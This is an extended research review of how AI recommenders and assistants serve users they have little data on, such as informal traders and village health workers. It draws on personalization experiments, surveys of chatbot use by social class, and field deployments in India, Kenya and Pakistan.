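Across all visits, the algorithm got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editor. But when the researchers compared visits by the same reader, it got about 4% more. The second comparison excludes people who visited only once, because they saw only one version. So whether the algorithm does better than the editor overall depends on how much weight goes to the readers it has the least data on.

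The algorithm did as well as the editor for readers with close to average tastes, even without personal data. It did worse at first for readers with unusual tastes, but improved more as they returned. When more people had visited the site the day before, the algorithm did better only for readers with average tastes. This is direct evidence that more data from the majority may not help people who differ from it.

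Old data also lost value quickly. For six days in January 2018, a coding error stopped the algorithm from receiving new personal data, and its clicks fell to 11% below the editor's. Readers with longer histories were less affected.

In the published version of *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%. But clicks don't measure whether an article was worth reading.

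### Does poor service lead to less data?

If a system serves light users badly, they may use it less and leave even less data. Neophytou and colleagues describe this cycle as a possibility, but their data don't follow users over time. People could also become heavy users because the system happened to suit them from the start. People who became heavy users of Microsoft's Copilot already behaved differently in their early conversations, so light use isn't necessarily a result of poor service.

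The news experiment provides evidence for parts of the loop. The algorithm's suggestions improved as a reader's history grew. When the algorithm had no personal data, readers also clicked less on the other articles on the page, so a poor suggestion reduced the data from that visit. But the experiment can't show whether readers who got poor suggestions stopped coming, because each reader saw the editor's choice on some visits and the algorithm's on others. Claussen and colleagues also cite an online retail experiment in which adding personal data to a recommender increased engagement and purchases.

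A simple simulation shows how a group that leaves more often could shrink over time. Suppose an app starts with 900 office workers and 100 traders, and 90 new office workers and 10 new traders join each month. If 90% of the office workers but only 60% of the traders stay each month, the number of office workers remains at 900, while the number of traders falls towards 25, or under 3% of users. If the app then serves traders worse because it has less data on them, and only 50% stay, their number falls towards 20, and doesn't reach zero only because new traders keep joining.

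Meanwhile, the share of all users who stay each month rises from 87% to 89%, because many dissatisfied users have left. A developer who watched only this figure would think the app had improved. But these results follow entirely from the assumed rates. To observe the whole loop, researchers would have to give some new users better recommendations for months and compare how many of them stayed with how many of the others did.

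### What carries over to assistants

Unlike a new listener on LaunchCast, Adwoa can use her first message to tell an assistant what she needs. A recommender that accepts requests in words could use that information too, so the gaps measured on Amazon and Last.fm probably overstate the problem for systems built on language models. For anything she doesn't mention, the assistant still relies on its defaults, which play the same role as the list of popular videos.

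The news algorithm's quick improvement after about five visits may not carry over to AI assistants either. The algorithm only had to learn which kinds of article a reader clicked on, and most clicks were presumably the reader's own. If Adwoa's nephew asks on her behalf, the assistant may learn mainly about him from five more conversations.

The editor's success with new readers suggests that developers shouldn't always base defaults on what existing users like. People who know how market traders work might write better defaults for them, but few developers know traders as well as the editor knew the site's readers.

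Developers can also copy the design of the song study. Existing logs may contain few short answers, just as LaunchCast played few songs it expected people to dislike. Developers could show short answers to a random share of new users and long answers to the rest, so that they know each user's chance of seeing either kind. They would also have to ask all of these users for a rating.

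## Experiments on language models with little-known users

A developer can try to learn what each new user wants instead of giving everyone the same defaults. Several recent experiments test how well language models can do this for people without a history. Most use simulated users, and none identifies informal workers.

### The case for learning each person's preferences

If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on their average preference will be direct with everyone. Gârbacea (2026) uses this example in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* to argue that such training serves an average user who may not exist. If people also split 60/40 on formality and on detail, and the three preferences are unrelated, the share of people in the minority on at least one of them rises from 40% to 78%.

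Gârbacea claims that personalization helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off, but that holds only if the system identifies tastes correctly. Suppose 60% of people prefer one style, 40% prefer another, and the system identifies the preferred style correctly for 75% of each group. Compared with giving everyone the majority's style, personalization raises the share of people who get the style they prefer from 60% to 75%, but a quarter of the majority now get the wrong one.

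As evidence, Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark that supplies records of each user's past activity. Low-data users have few such records, so the result is weak evidence about them. Trying to learn a new user's preferences can even make answers worse. In the *PrefDisco* benchmark (2025), models have to discover preferences by asking questions. Bose, Li and colleagues report in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) that in 29% of attempts, the final answer suited the user less well than a generic one.

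### CAPE: five questions and other people's profiles

Bose and colleagues propose a method called CAPE, which asks a new user a few questions and infers the rest:

1. The developer collects complete profiles from many people. Each profile records how strongly a person wants features such as humour or formal definitions, or that the person has no preference.
2. A small statistical model learns which preferences tend to occur together.
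3. For a new user, the system starts from the average profile. It then asks about a feature it is very uncertain about, or one whose answer would reduce its uncertainty about the user's tastes the most.
4. After each answer, it updates its estimates for all the other features.
5. After five questions, a language model writes an answer to suit the estimated profile.

In the version that Bose and colleagues tested, the estimate for feature *c* comes from a linear formula:

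$$v_c = \beta_c \cdot z + \varepsilon$$

Here *z* encodes the user's answers so far, β contains weights learned from other people's profiles, and ε is random error. In one example, after a user rejects a conversational tone, the next question is about formal definitions, because people who prefer one rarely prefer the other.

The researchers compared CAPE with reinforcement learning, which trained a language model to ask questions by rewarding it for good final answers. They used problems from four subjects, with 50 simulated users per problem. A generic answer scores 0, and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's profile scores 100:

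| Subject | Average profile, no questions | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Average | 75.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |

CAPE beat reinforcement learning by 12 points, but it beat the average profile by only 5. Most of its success therefore came from knowing what people in this population usually want. Its questions also depended on that knowledge, since asking more questions improved the results very slowly without the correlations from other people's profiles.

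The researchers tested CAPE on new problems but not on a new kind of user, which is a concern for groups missing from the profiles. They also removed features that fewer than three users cared about, so the test excludes the rarest preferences.

Correlations learned mainly from one group can mislead a system about another. Suppose traders supply 5% of the profiles and office workers 95%. All the traders want short answers, and 80% also want a worked example. Half of the office workers want short answers, and 10% of those also want an example. When Adwoa, the tomato seller, asks for a short answer, the correlations imply a 17% chance that she wants an example. The system may then ask her about a preference it is less sure of and never discover the mistake.

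Choosing some questions at random could reduce this risk while adding few questions. In the experiment, six random questions worked about as well as five carefully chosen ones.

### T-POP: learning from choices during the conversation

T-POP needs no profiles from other people. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small reward model for each user. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and T-POP scores each candidate for the next token:

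$$\text{score} = \pi + \omega \times r$$

π is the probability that the language model gives the token, *r* is the user's reward model's score for the text with that token added, and ω sets how much the user's taste counts.

T-POP writes two answers at the same time. For one, it always takes the token with the highest score. For the other, it adds a bonus for tokens whose reward is uncertain, so that the user's choice between the answers is more informative. After each choice, it uses the Bradley-Terry formula to refit the reward model to all the user's choices so far.

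The reward model starts untrained, so other users' tastes can't bias it, but the user has to supply all the data by reading pairs of answers and comparing them. In the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated users who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. In the experiments that tracked progress towards concise answers, most of the improvement came within 20 comparisons, and performance peaked after 40 to 60. Someone who asks one question a month would need more than a year and a half to make 20 comparisons.

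Asking for a short answer may work about as well as T-POP. When GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more concise, T-POP's answers beat the ordinary ones 88% of the time on average, and so did answers from the same models when they were instructed to be concise. However, a separate reward model gave T-POP a higher average score, 0.60, compared with 0.45 for the instruction and 0.41 for ordinary answers.

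Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested models on 1,300 preferences of 100 invented users. Models followed preferences less well when users only implied them, for instance by describing a bad experience, and when the conversation history was long.

T-POP seems to work almost as well when users choose somewhat inconsistently. When Qu and colleagues reversed 30% of the choices at random, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649. With 90% reversed, it was still 0.493, above the 0.451 of an untrained reward model. A method that learned only from those choices should have learned nearly the opposite of the user's taste, so part of the improvement may not come from the user's choices. Random reversals also differ from a nephew's consistent choices, which T-POP would learn as if they were Adwoa's.

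### Agentic-Priors: letting a language model guess

A developer with no data from comparable users can ask a language model what a new user probably wants. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, turn such guesses into a prior. For a choice between trains and cars in Switzerland, the method works as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the choice and, optionally, some facts about the traveller, such as age and income.
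2. It states how much the traveller would pay to save an hour, and how much extra they would pay for one kind of transport over another.
3. A formula converts these amounts into weights. At 30 francs an hour, for example, saving 20 minutes is worth 10 francs.
4. The weights become the centre of the prior, and each real choice then updates it.

The researchers set the width of the prior themselves because the model's stated ranges were far too narrow. They had to widen those ranges about sixteenfold before the system learned well from real choices.

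To predict a choice, the method uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_l e^{u_l}}$$

Here *u* is an option's total value to the user. It is the sum of the option's attributes, such as price and travel time, each multiplied by the user's weight for that attribute.

Unlike CAPE and T-POP, Agentic-Priors faced real people's choices. Arcanjo and colleagues used seven existing datasets and set aside 100 people from each. The table shows how often predictions were correct before the system had seen any of a person's choices. The last column comes from a statistical model fitted to the choices of everyone else in the dataset:

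| Choice | Random guess | Language model, task only | Language model, with facts about the person | Other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 35% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| London travel | 25% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 71.1% |
| New cars, US | 33% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.0% |
| New cars, China | 33% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.5% |
| Electric or petrol car | 50% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 65.8% |
| Beer | 33% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 46.1% |
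| Credit cards | 50% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.1% |

The researchers also calculated how many people a survey would need to match the language model's guesses. By log-loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, it would need roughly 6 to 40 people. By accuracy, it would need about six at most, except for beer, where it would need about 65. If traders' choices resemble those in the seven datasets, interviewing 40 typical traders would probably be more useful than asking a language model about them.

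Facts about the person improved accuracy for three of the choices and reduced it for the other four, although some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. For Chinese car buyers, facts such as age, income and city raised the log-loss from 1.08 to 1.15, which is worse than the 1.10 scored by a prior that contained no information. For US buyers who answered the same survey, the language model beat the uninformed prior with or without personal facts. The model may have made wrong assumptions about Chinese buyers, or it may be worse at estimating prices in yuan.

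The prior in this method comes from the text the language model was trained on. Other people probably wrote much of the text about market traders. The seven datasets can't show how accurate the prior would be for traders, because people who buy new cars or compare credit cards don't represent most informal workers well.

### Protecting small groups during training

A developer can also change the training itself so that small groups count for more. MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, trains a separate reward model for each group. It then adjusts the language model to raise the score of the group it serves worst:

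$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u] - \beta D(\pi, \pi_0) \right\}$$

The expectation is the average reward that group *u* gets from the trained model π. The last term is the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model π₀.

This protects a group only if its reward model is accurate, which requires data. In a test with film reviews, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025, *SharedRep-RLHF*) found that a minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. Their own method learns a set of common features from everyone's comparisons, then estimates only how much each group values each feature. If traders supply 200 of 10,000 comparisons, the method still learns the common features from all 10,000.

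The table shows the minority's average score for film reviews and for explanations of maths problems. With perfect knowledge of both groups' tastes, the scores would be 0.808 and 0.415:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
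| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

When the minority supplied only 1% of the data, SharedRep-RLHF closed at least 40% of the gap between MaxMin-RLHF and perfect knowledge in both tasks. In maths, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, apparently because the group then had enough data of its own and drawing on the majority's data did more harm than good.

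The researchers created the two groups artificially and gave them some shared tastes. In the review task, for instance, both groups liked short reviews, and the minority also wanted positive ones. Traders and office workers may have less in common. If traders value something that the shared features don't capture, such as advice that works without a refrigerator, SharedRep-RLHF can't learn it by adjusting weights.

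P-GRPO protects groups at a later stage, when the developer uses rewards to adjust the language model. The usual algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers and compares each one's reward with their average. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, instead compare it with the rewards that the user's group has received so far:

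$$A = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

*R* is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of past rewards for group *p*. Suppose the group's past rewards average 0.3, and three new answers score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. GRPO discourages the 0.4 answer because it is below the three answers' average of 0.5. P-GRPO encourages all three because each scores above the group's past average.

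Accuracy at predicting which film a person would watch next rose from 71.9% with GRPO to 75.7% with P-GRPO. In another comparison in the same paper, accuracy rose only from 63.8% to 65.8%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed only slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points, so the method improved average accuracy more than it reduced inequality between groups.

All three methods require the developer to know or infer each person's group. Wang and colleagues inferred groups from people's profiles and film histories, and the gain disappeared when they assigned people to groups at random. The film data come from MovieLens, which leaves out people with few ratings. A user who has asked three questions may be impossible to place in the right group.

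### How people of different social classes use chatbots

If people from different classes write differently, an assistant might be able to infer something about a user from the first message. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in the UK and the US through Prolific. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, and the researchers called steps 1 to 3 lower class and steps 8 to 10 upper class. They also collected 6,482 prompts that participants said they had recently sent to chatbots:

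| | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a prompt, in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Concreteness of words (1 = abstract, 5 = concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with greetings or similar phrases | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Prompts with jargon | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |

Prompts from lower-class and upper-class participants differ greatly in length, though a few very long prompts can raise an average. The difference in concreteness is statistically significant but tiny. According to the paper's abstract, lower-class participants more often wrote "hello" and "thank you", but that difference was not statistically significant.

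A user's class was hard to recognise from the wording of a prompt. A simple classifier scored 39 out of 100 on a measure that weights the three classes equally, compared with roughly 30 for random guessing. An assistant that guessed a user's class from one message would often be wrong.

The classes differed more clearly in what they used chatbots for. Lower-class participants used them less often, and more for general knowledge, brainstorming and casual conversation. Middle-class and upper-class participants used them more for writing, coding and data analysis. Participants also had different aims when they asked about the same subject. When asking about money, lower-class participants wanted to know how to reduce debt, while upper-class participants wanted to know how long to invest for. A system that learned how to answer finance questions mainly from upper-class users could easily give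 lower-class users unsuitable advice.

Lower class is only a rough stand-in for informal work, since low-paid British cashiers usually have contracts. Participants were also comfortable enough online to take paid surveys, and some may have invented their prompts or had a chatbot write them.

### What models do when they know a user's class

Language models seem to exaggerate class differences when someone names the class. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, collected 3,677 Reddit posts and the captions of 1,094 YouTube videos. They inferred class from the subject, counting texts about poverty and frugality as lower class and texts about hobbies such as golf and sailing as upper class. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text and had them write the rest. They compared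 the results with the real texts on 94 features of style, such as word length and pronoun use.

When class wasn't mentioned, the models adapted only slightly to the writer, even when told to keep the same style. When the instruction also named the writer's class, all four models exaggerated the class difference in word length. Their lower-class versions used shorter words than real lower-class writers on Reddit, and their upper-class versions used longer words than real upper-class writers. Mistral and Qwen also reversed the difference in post length, making upper-class posts longer than lower-class ones when the real upper-class posts were shorter.

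An assistant that stores the note "street vendor" might similarly write in an exaggerated version of how it expects vendors to talk. The study doesn't test this directly, because continuing someone's post differs from answering their question. Its measure of class is crude, since well-paid people discuss frugality too. Newer models may also imitate style better.

It is probably safer for a developer to use such a note to decide what to ask. Adwoa's trade is a good reason to check whether she has cold storage, but it is weak evidence of whether she wants simple words.

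### Simulated people as substitutes for missing ones

A developer who can't reach traders could ask a language model to simulate them. Arcanjo and colleagues provide a test of this idea, because they also had the language model predict people's choices directly from facts about them. It was right 42% to 57% of the time, depending on the dataset. For the choice between an electric and a petrol car, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, whereas the model fitted to other people's real choices reached 66%. Beer was the only case where the simulated choices did slightly better than real data from other people.

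Simulated traders could also be too similar to one another, as the simulated raters in PRISM-X were. They would then hide the differences between a vegetable seller and a tailor, and a developer might conclude that one default suits all traders.

Simulated users can also make a method look better than it is. Bose and colleagues' simulated users normally gave minimal answers. When the researchers made them more talkative, the reinforcement learning system began to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier. The simulated user went along with it, though a real trader would probably have objected.

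Simulations are more useful for ruling out methods. A method that can't identify the taste of a simulated user who answers every question consistently is unlikely to work for a real person who answers two questions and leaves.

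## Field studies of chatbots among low-income and informal workers

Several teams have given chatbots to people who probably appear rarely in the logs of ChatGPT and Claude, such as village health workers and small farmers, and studied how those people used them. Unlike simulations, these studies let researchers ask real users why they stopped using a chatbot.

### Whom the deployments reached

India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) are village women who are officially volunteers, though the government pays them for each task. Their work resembles informal employment, although a public programme organises it. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) gave 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan a WhatsApp chatbot for 107 days. It answered health questions in Hindi, by text or voice, and forwarded those it couldn't answer to 15 nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs. Of the 18 ASHAs interviewed,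 15 had completed 12th grade and six had a degree, so the group had more schooling than many informal workers.

Many small farmers are also informal workers. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, which farmers could reach through ordinary phone lines, WhatsApp or apps. The research firm 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 of these farmers. About 30% had a university degree or another higher qualification, so they too were better educated than the average smallholder.

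The ILO has tested a WhatsApp business adviser called SABY, mainly in Kenya. *Africa's Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that the ILO counted 838 users and more than 64,000 messages by July 2026. Some users asked about staffing, which suggests they employ other people. Tsipursky doesn't report how many of the businesses were unregistered.

*WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues, 2025) studied a general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp. The researchers recruited people in Pakistan, Sudan and African communities in the United States through personal contacts. Participants had to speak English and type their questions. The researchers collected little information about them, so WaLLM's users may be no poorer than ChatGPT's.

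| Chatbot | People | Period | What they asked about | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASHABot | 20 ASHAs | 107 days | Pregnancy, childcare, family planning | 96% of poll replies called the answer helpful |
| Five farm services | Over 800 surveyed farmers | One survey | Farming, including crops and weather | Net promoter score of 60 |
| SABY | 838 entrepreneurs | Up to July 2026 | Stock records, staffing, growth | None reported by Tsipursky |
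| WaLLM | 96 English speakers | 11 months | Health (28%), general knowledge (17%) | Users let most bad answers pass |

A net promoter score is the percentage of people who are very likely to recommend a service (9 or 10 out of 10) minus the percentage who give it 6 or less.

In all of these deployments, averages may hide large differences between users. SABY's figures work out to about 76 messages per entrepreneur, including the chatbot's replies. ASHAs sent an average of 88 messages each, but one sent 555 and two sent none. On WaLLM, 6% of users sent 80% of the questions used in the researchers' topic breakdown. Health was about four times as common a topic as in a global study of ChatGPT, but that could reflect the interests of half a dozen people.

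### When low use doesn't mean low interest

In *Kissan-Dost* (2026), farmers received advice based on sensors in their fields, first through a dashboard for 15 days and then through a WhatsApp chatbot for another 15. They had largely stopped using the dashboard by the second week, but the same farmers used the chatbot almost every day. A developer with only the dashboard's logs might have concluded that the farmers didn't want the information. The comparison has weaknesses, because the dashboard always came first and the weather may have changed. The chatbot also sent alerts, for instance when a field needed water, which probably prompted some of the use.

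Language can have a similar effect. Digital Green, the non-profit that runs the farm chatbot Farmer.Chat, reports that Ethiopian farmers now ask about four questions per visit, up from about two and a half, and credits better language support. If that is right, the earlier visits were short partly because the chatbot handled the farmers' languages badly. But this is Digital Green's interpretation, and the new version also changed how the chatbot holds a conversation.

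Session length is a poor measure of interest. People who used WaLLM once stayed for an average of 2.5 minutes, while the eight most regular users, who were active on an average of 133 days, had sessions of only 3.7 minutes.

People who write short messages don't necessarily want short answers. Teng (2026), in *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool*, observed seven migrant domestic workers in Singapore, each in a single session with a chatbot. The study doesn't report whether they worked informally. The workers' English was limited, so they often wrote short messages in broken English, and three said they were more comfortable in their own language. One was pleased that after so little input "it can reply a long long thing that is correct". If the chatbot had matched the length of her messages, she wouldn't have received the long reply she liked.

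Choices people make because of price can also look like preferences. In *Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026), 13 women at a college in a low-income part of Lahore used a chatbot about menstrual health for two weeks and sent 403 messages. The researchers put it on WhatsApp because students relied on subsidised data packages that covered social media. A developer who saw only that the women used WhatsApp might think they disliked other apps.

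The tasks people use AI for may reflect their skills and spare time. Malik, Naz and colleagues (2026), in *Adopted, not embedded*, surveyed 3,072 women entrepreneurs in low- and middle-income countries. Of those who used AI frequently, 66% used it for marketing but only 40% for bookkeeping and finance. They attribute such gaps to a lack of time, skills and confidence as well as to differences in interest. The respondents were digitally connected, so the figures probably don't apply to most informal workers. But they suggest that developers shouldn't conclude that few people want help with bookkeeping just because few ask for it.

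Fear can keep a subject out of the logs. One ASHA typed a question about menstruation and then deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to the chatbot was writing the answers. Another didn't ask about domestic violence because she feared someone could trace the question to her.

The ASHAs' supervisors had similar worries. The chatbot asked them 6,915 times whether they would answer a question, and they agreed 1,491 times. Some were overworked, but most ignored questions they couldn't answer rather than admit on record that they didn't know. Their answers were therefore missing not at random, so a developer who looked only at the answers they gave would overestimate what they knew.

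To separate constraints from preferences, a developer could remove a constraint for randomly chosen users, for example by paying for their mobile data. If those users then asked many more questions than the others, cost had been holding them back. If they didn't, the developer could rule out cost as the main reason they asked so few, but would still have to consider workload, language and privacy.

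### Praise from participants

People may also praise a chatbot to be polite. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) visited 20 ASHAs in 12 villages in southern Rajasthan, and each tried a training chatbot that played a woman with doubts about contraception. Poor connections disrupted four sessions. Of the 16 ASHAs who completed the exercise, 14 praised how realistic the simulated woman was or how easy the chatbot was to use.

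Sehgal and colleagues warn that novelty and a wish to please the researchers may have influenced these comments. The researchers were in the room, and several ASHAs seemed to think the government was evaluating them. If half of the 16 ASHAs really liked the chatbot and three quarters of the others praised it anyway, 14 would have praised it. The comments alone can't show how much of the praise was sincere.

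During the same visits, 19 of the 20 ASHAs said they had heard of ASHA Saheli, ASHABot's name on WhatsApp, but none had used it in the past month. In 2024, by contrast, 96% of poll replies were positive, although those replies came from a different group of ASHAs and covered only answers that someone chose to rate.

When Sehgal and colleagues asked about the chatbot, one ASHA described her workload and another said she couldn't afford to use WhatsApp to give people information. A local non-profit helped both groups with data costs, so these are probably not the whole explanation. Another difference is that a field worker regularly phoned participants during the 2024 trial to help and encourage them. The researchers think the chatbot's design is probably not the cause, but several ASHAs seemed to confuse it with other tools, so their answers are weak evidence about its design.

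The farm survey shows that a high overall score can conceal some users' difficulties. The average net promoter score was 60, well above the benchmarks of 26 for similar services in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. Yet 33% of farmers didn't find the information easy to understand, and this was more common among those with less education. Half of the farmers who hadn't applied the advice said they lacked money or couldn't get supplies such as seed or fertiliser. A developer who assumed these farmers didn't want the advice would misread them, though the advice may also have been unsuited to their budgets.

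Questions about a particular occasion may produce franker answers than general ones. One ASHA told Sehgal and colleagues that she had no difficulty communicating with villagers, but later in the interview she described a family she had repeatedly tried to advise without success. A researcher could similarly ask Adwoa, the tomato seller in Kumasi, about the last answer she couldn't use, rather than whether she likes the assistant.

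Users who say nothing may not be satisfied. Eltigani and colleagues judged about 9% of a sample of WaLLM's answers unacceptable, for example because they were inaccurate. After nearly two thirds of these answers, the user didn't correct the chatbot, rephrase the question or ask for another answer. That share is uncertain because the sample contained only about 30 bad answers. Still, on large platforms, where few people rate answers, developers could easily mistake an unnoticed error for a good answer.

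### Questions asked for someone else

Several of these chatbots served people who didn't use the phone themselves. ASHAs outside the 2024 trial had participants ask the chatbot questions for them. One participant asked how to protect newborns from the heat and played the answer aloud to the 16 or 17 ASHAs around her. Two supervisors who were next-door neighbors used each other's phones to answer questions.

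Farmer.Chat began as a tool for intermediaries, going first to more than 5,000 government farm advisers in five Indian states, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. Digital Green's *Women Who Grow* describes community workers in Odisha who use it to answer questions from a farming collective. One account can therefore represent dozens of farmers.

This is a problem for assistants that store notes about each user. ASHABot was built for health workers, but a general assistant might assume that all the questions from an account concern its owner. The questions below come from ASHABot's logs, and the notes are hypothetical:

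| Question | Note an assistant might store | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What to do if a pregnant woman is HIV-positive | The user is pregnant and has HIV | She advises pregnant women |
| How to care for a child who weighs two kilos | The user has an underweight baby | She visits families with newborns |
| Why periods stop after a contraceptive injection | The user has had the injection | A woman in her village is worried about it |

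Such notes could lead the assistant to give the ASHA advice for an illness she doesn't have. Someone who borrowed her phone might also see the notes and believe them.

The assistant could misjudge preferences in the same way. Suppose an ASHA asks 60 questions for herself and 40 for her neighbours. She wants detailed answers 80% of the time, and they want them 20% of the time. If the record reflected each person's preference, the account's average would be 56%, which is too low for her and much too high for her neighbours. If she rates all the answers according to her own taste, the record shows 80% and omits her neighbours' preferences.

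A helper may also change the question before the assistant receives it. Before the interviews, Sehgal and colleagues had each ASHA take a phone call from an actor who played a woman seeking advice on family planning. Some callers worried about who would cook and look after the children while they recovered from sterilisation. Most ASHAs reassured the caller instead of making a practical plan, and in most calls they never asked what she herself wanted. This is only indirect evidence, because the ASHAs weren't passing questions to a chatbot. If they had been, they might have asked about the operation and left out the caller's worries about cooking and childcare.

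Shared phones add the risk that someone else will read the conversation. Shahnawaz and colleagues note that many Pakistani women share devices and expect relatives to monitor them. A woman may avoid a subject because her brother could read the answer. An assistant would avoid some mistakes by asking whom a question was for, but she might not answer truthfully.

### Collecting preferences by voice and in person

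Interviewers can collect many questions from people who don't use chatbots. *AgAsk* (2022) cites a project that collected 2,100 questions in Swahili by interviewing 100 farmers in person. Most farmers under 40 preferred to send short, simple text messages, whereas older ones preferred full questions. These results concern how farmers like to ask, so a developer would still have to find out what kind of answer they want.

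Collecting 1,000 judgements of chatbot answers would cost 10,000 rupees at the rate the data company Karya paid its workers in India for this work. Recruitment, training and checking would add to that, and a team that had to travel to people without smartphones would probably spend much more.

Requests for unpaid work can produce very little. The 6,915 requests to the ASHAs' supervisors led to 788 messages, and enough supervisors agreed on an answer for only 19 questions. The supervisors were busy and received nothing for the extra work.

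Voice makes it easier to take part but creates new errors. ASHAs sent 470 voice messages and typed only 251, some of which they may have dictated. They sent most of their messages (1,040) by tapping questions the chatbot suggested, partly because they found it hard to formulate follow-up questions. A developer who used the logs to learn what ASHAs wanted to know would mostly be reading the chatbot's suggestions.

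The chatbot also transcribed some words incorrectly. It rendered a question about a baby's slow breathing as one about a "slow mother-in-law", though it still inferred the likely meaning. After seeing such mistakes, a few ASHAs avoided asking critical questions by voice. Others worried that people nearby would overhear them. Collecting preferences only by voice could therefore miss the subjects on which a wrong answer matters most. Better speech recognition would help with the transcription errors. CGAP, a research partnership on financial inclusion, reports that Digital Green is collecting recordings from diverse users to improve it.

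Sehgal and colleagues propose a training scheme in which ASHAs would call an ordinary phone line each day for one to two weeks, talk with an AI for five minutes, and receive a small payment for each call. The calls would need no app or mobile data. A developer might be able to collect preferences the same way, by playing traders two spoken answers and asking which they prefer.

Workers' organisations could help to find participants. Tsipursky suggests that every AI service for informal businesses should start with a paid council of vendors and other workers, including people who share phones, who could reject features they don't need. He gives no example of such a council, so its cost and the amount of data it would produce are unknown. However, Sehgal and colleagues, who recruited through a partner organisation, warn that their participants may have found it hard to refuse because the organisation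 already worked with them.

### What a study of 20 people can establish

Small studies are good for finding out why something happens. If a problem affects one person in ten, a random sample of 20 people has an 88% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of seven has a 52% chance. A researcher can then ask that person what went wrong. Researchers could not have learned from a usage log why the ASHA deleted her question about menstruation.

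Two of the 20 participants in Sehgal and colleagues' study wanted to play the training chatbot's voice to reluctant family members to persuade them. A sample of 20 is too small to measure how common this is. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. They were also recruited from one organisation in one district, and the researchers say their findings aren't estimates of prevalence. Measuring a share to within 5 percentage points would take a random sample of about 385 people.

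A larger sample alone wouldn't let researchers count misreadings, which are differences between what a system infers and what a person wants. They would have to record both for the same people. Ramjee and colleagues had logs and interviews, but their chatbot didn't try to infer each ASHA's preferences. Large surveys cover more people but provide less detail about each. 60 Decibels' *Lean Data Insights For Digital Green* (2025), a survey of 450 Farmer.Chat users in Kenya, warns that counts of downloads and registered users don't reflect farmers' experience, but it leaves out farmers who never tried the chatbot.

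A randomised trial of Farmer.Chat in Kenya is due to run until March 2027. According to its registration, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (2025), it will measure farmers' knowledge, use of new methods, productivity and income, which should show whether the chatbot helps them. To learn what kind of answers farmers prefer, researchers would also have to ask them, because a farmer's income could rise even if the chatbot consistently gave her longer answers than she wanted.
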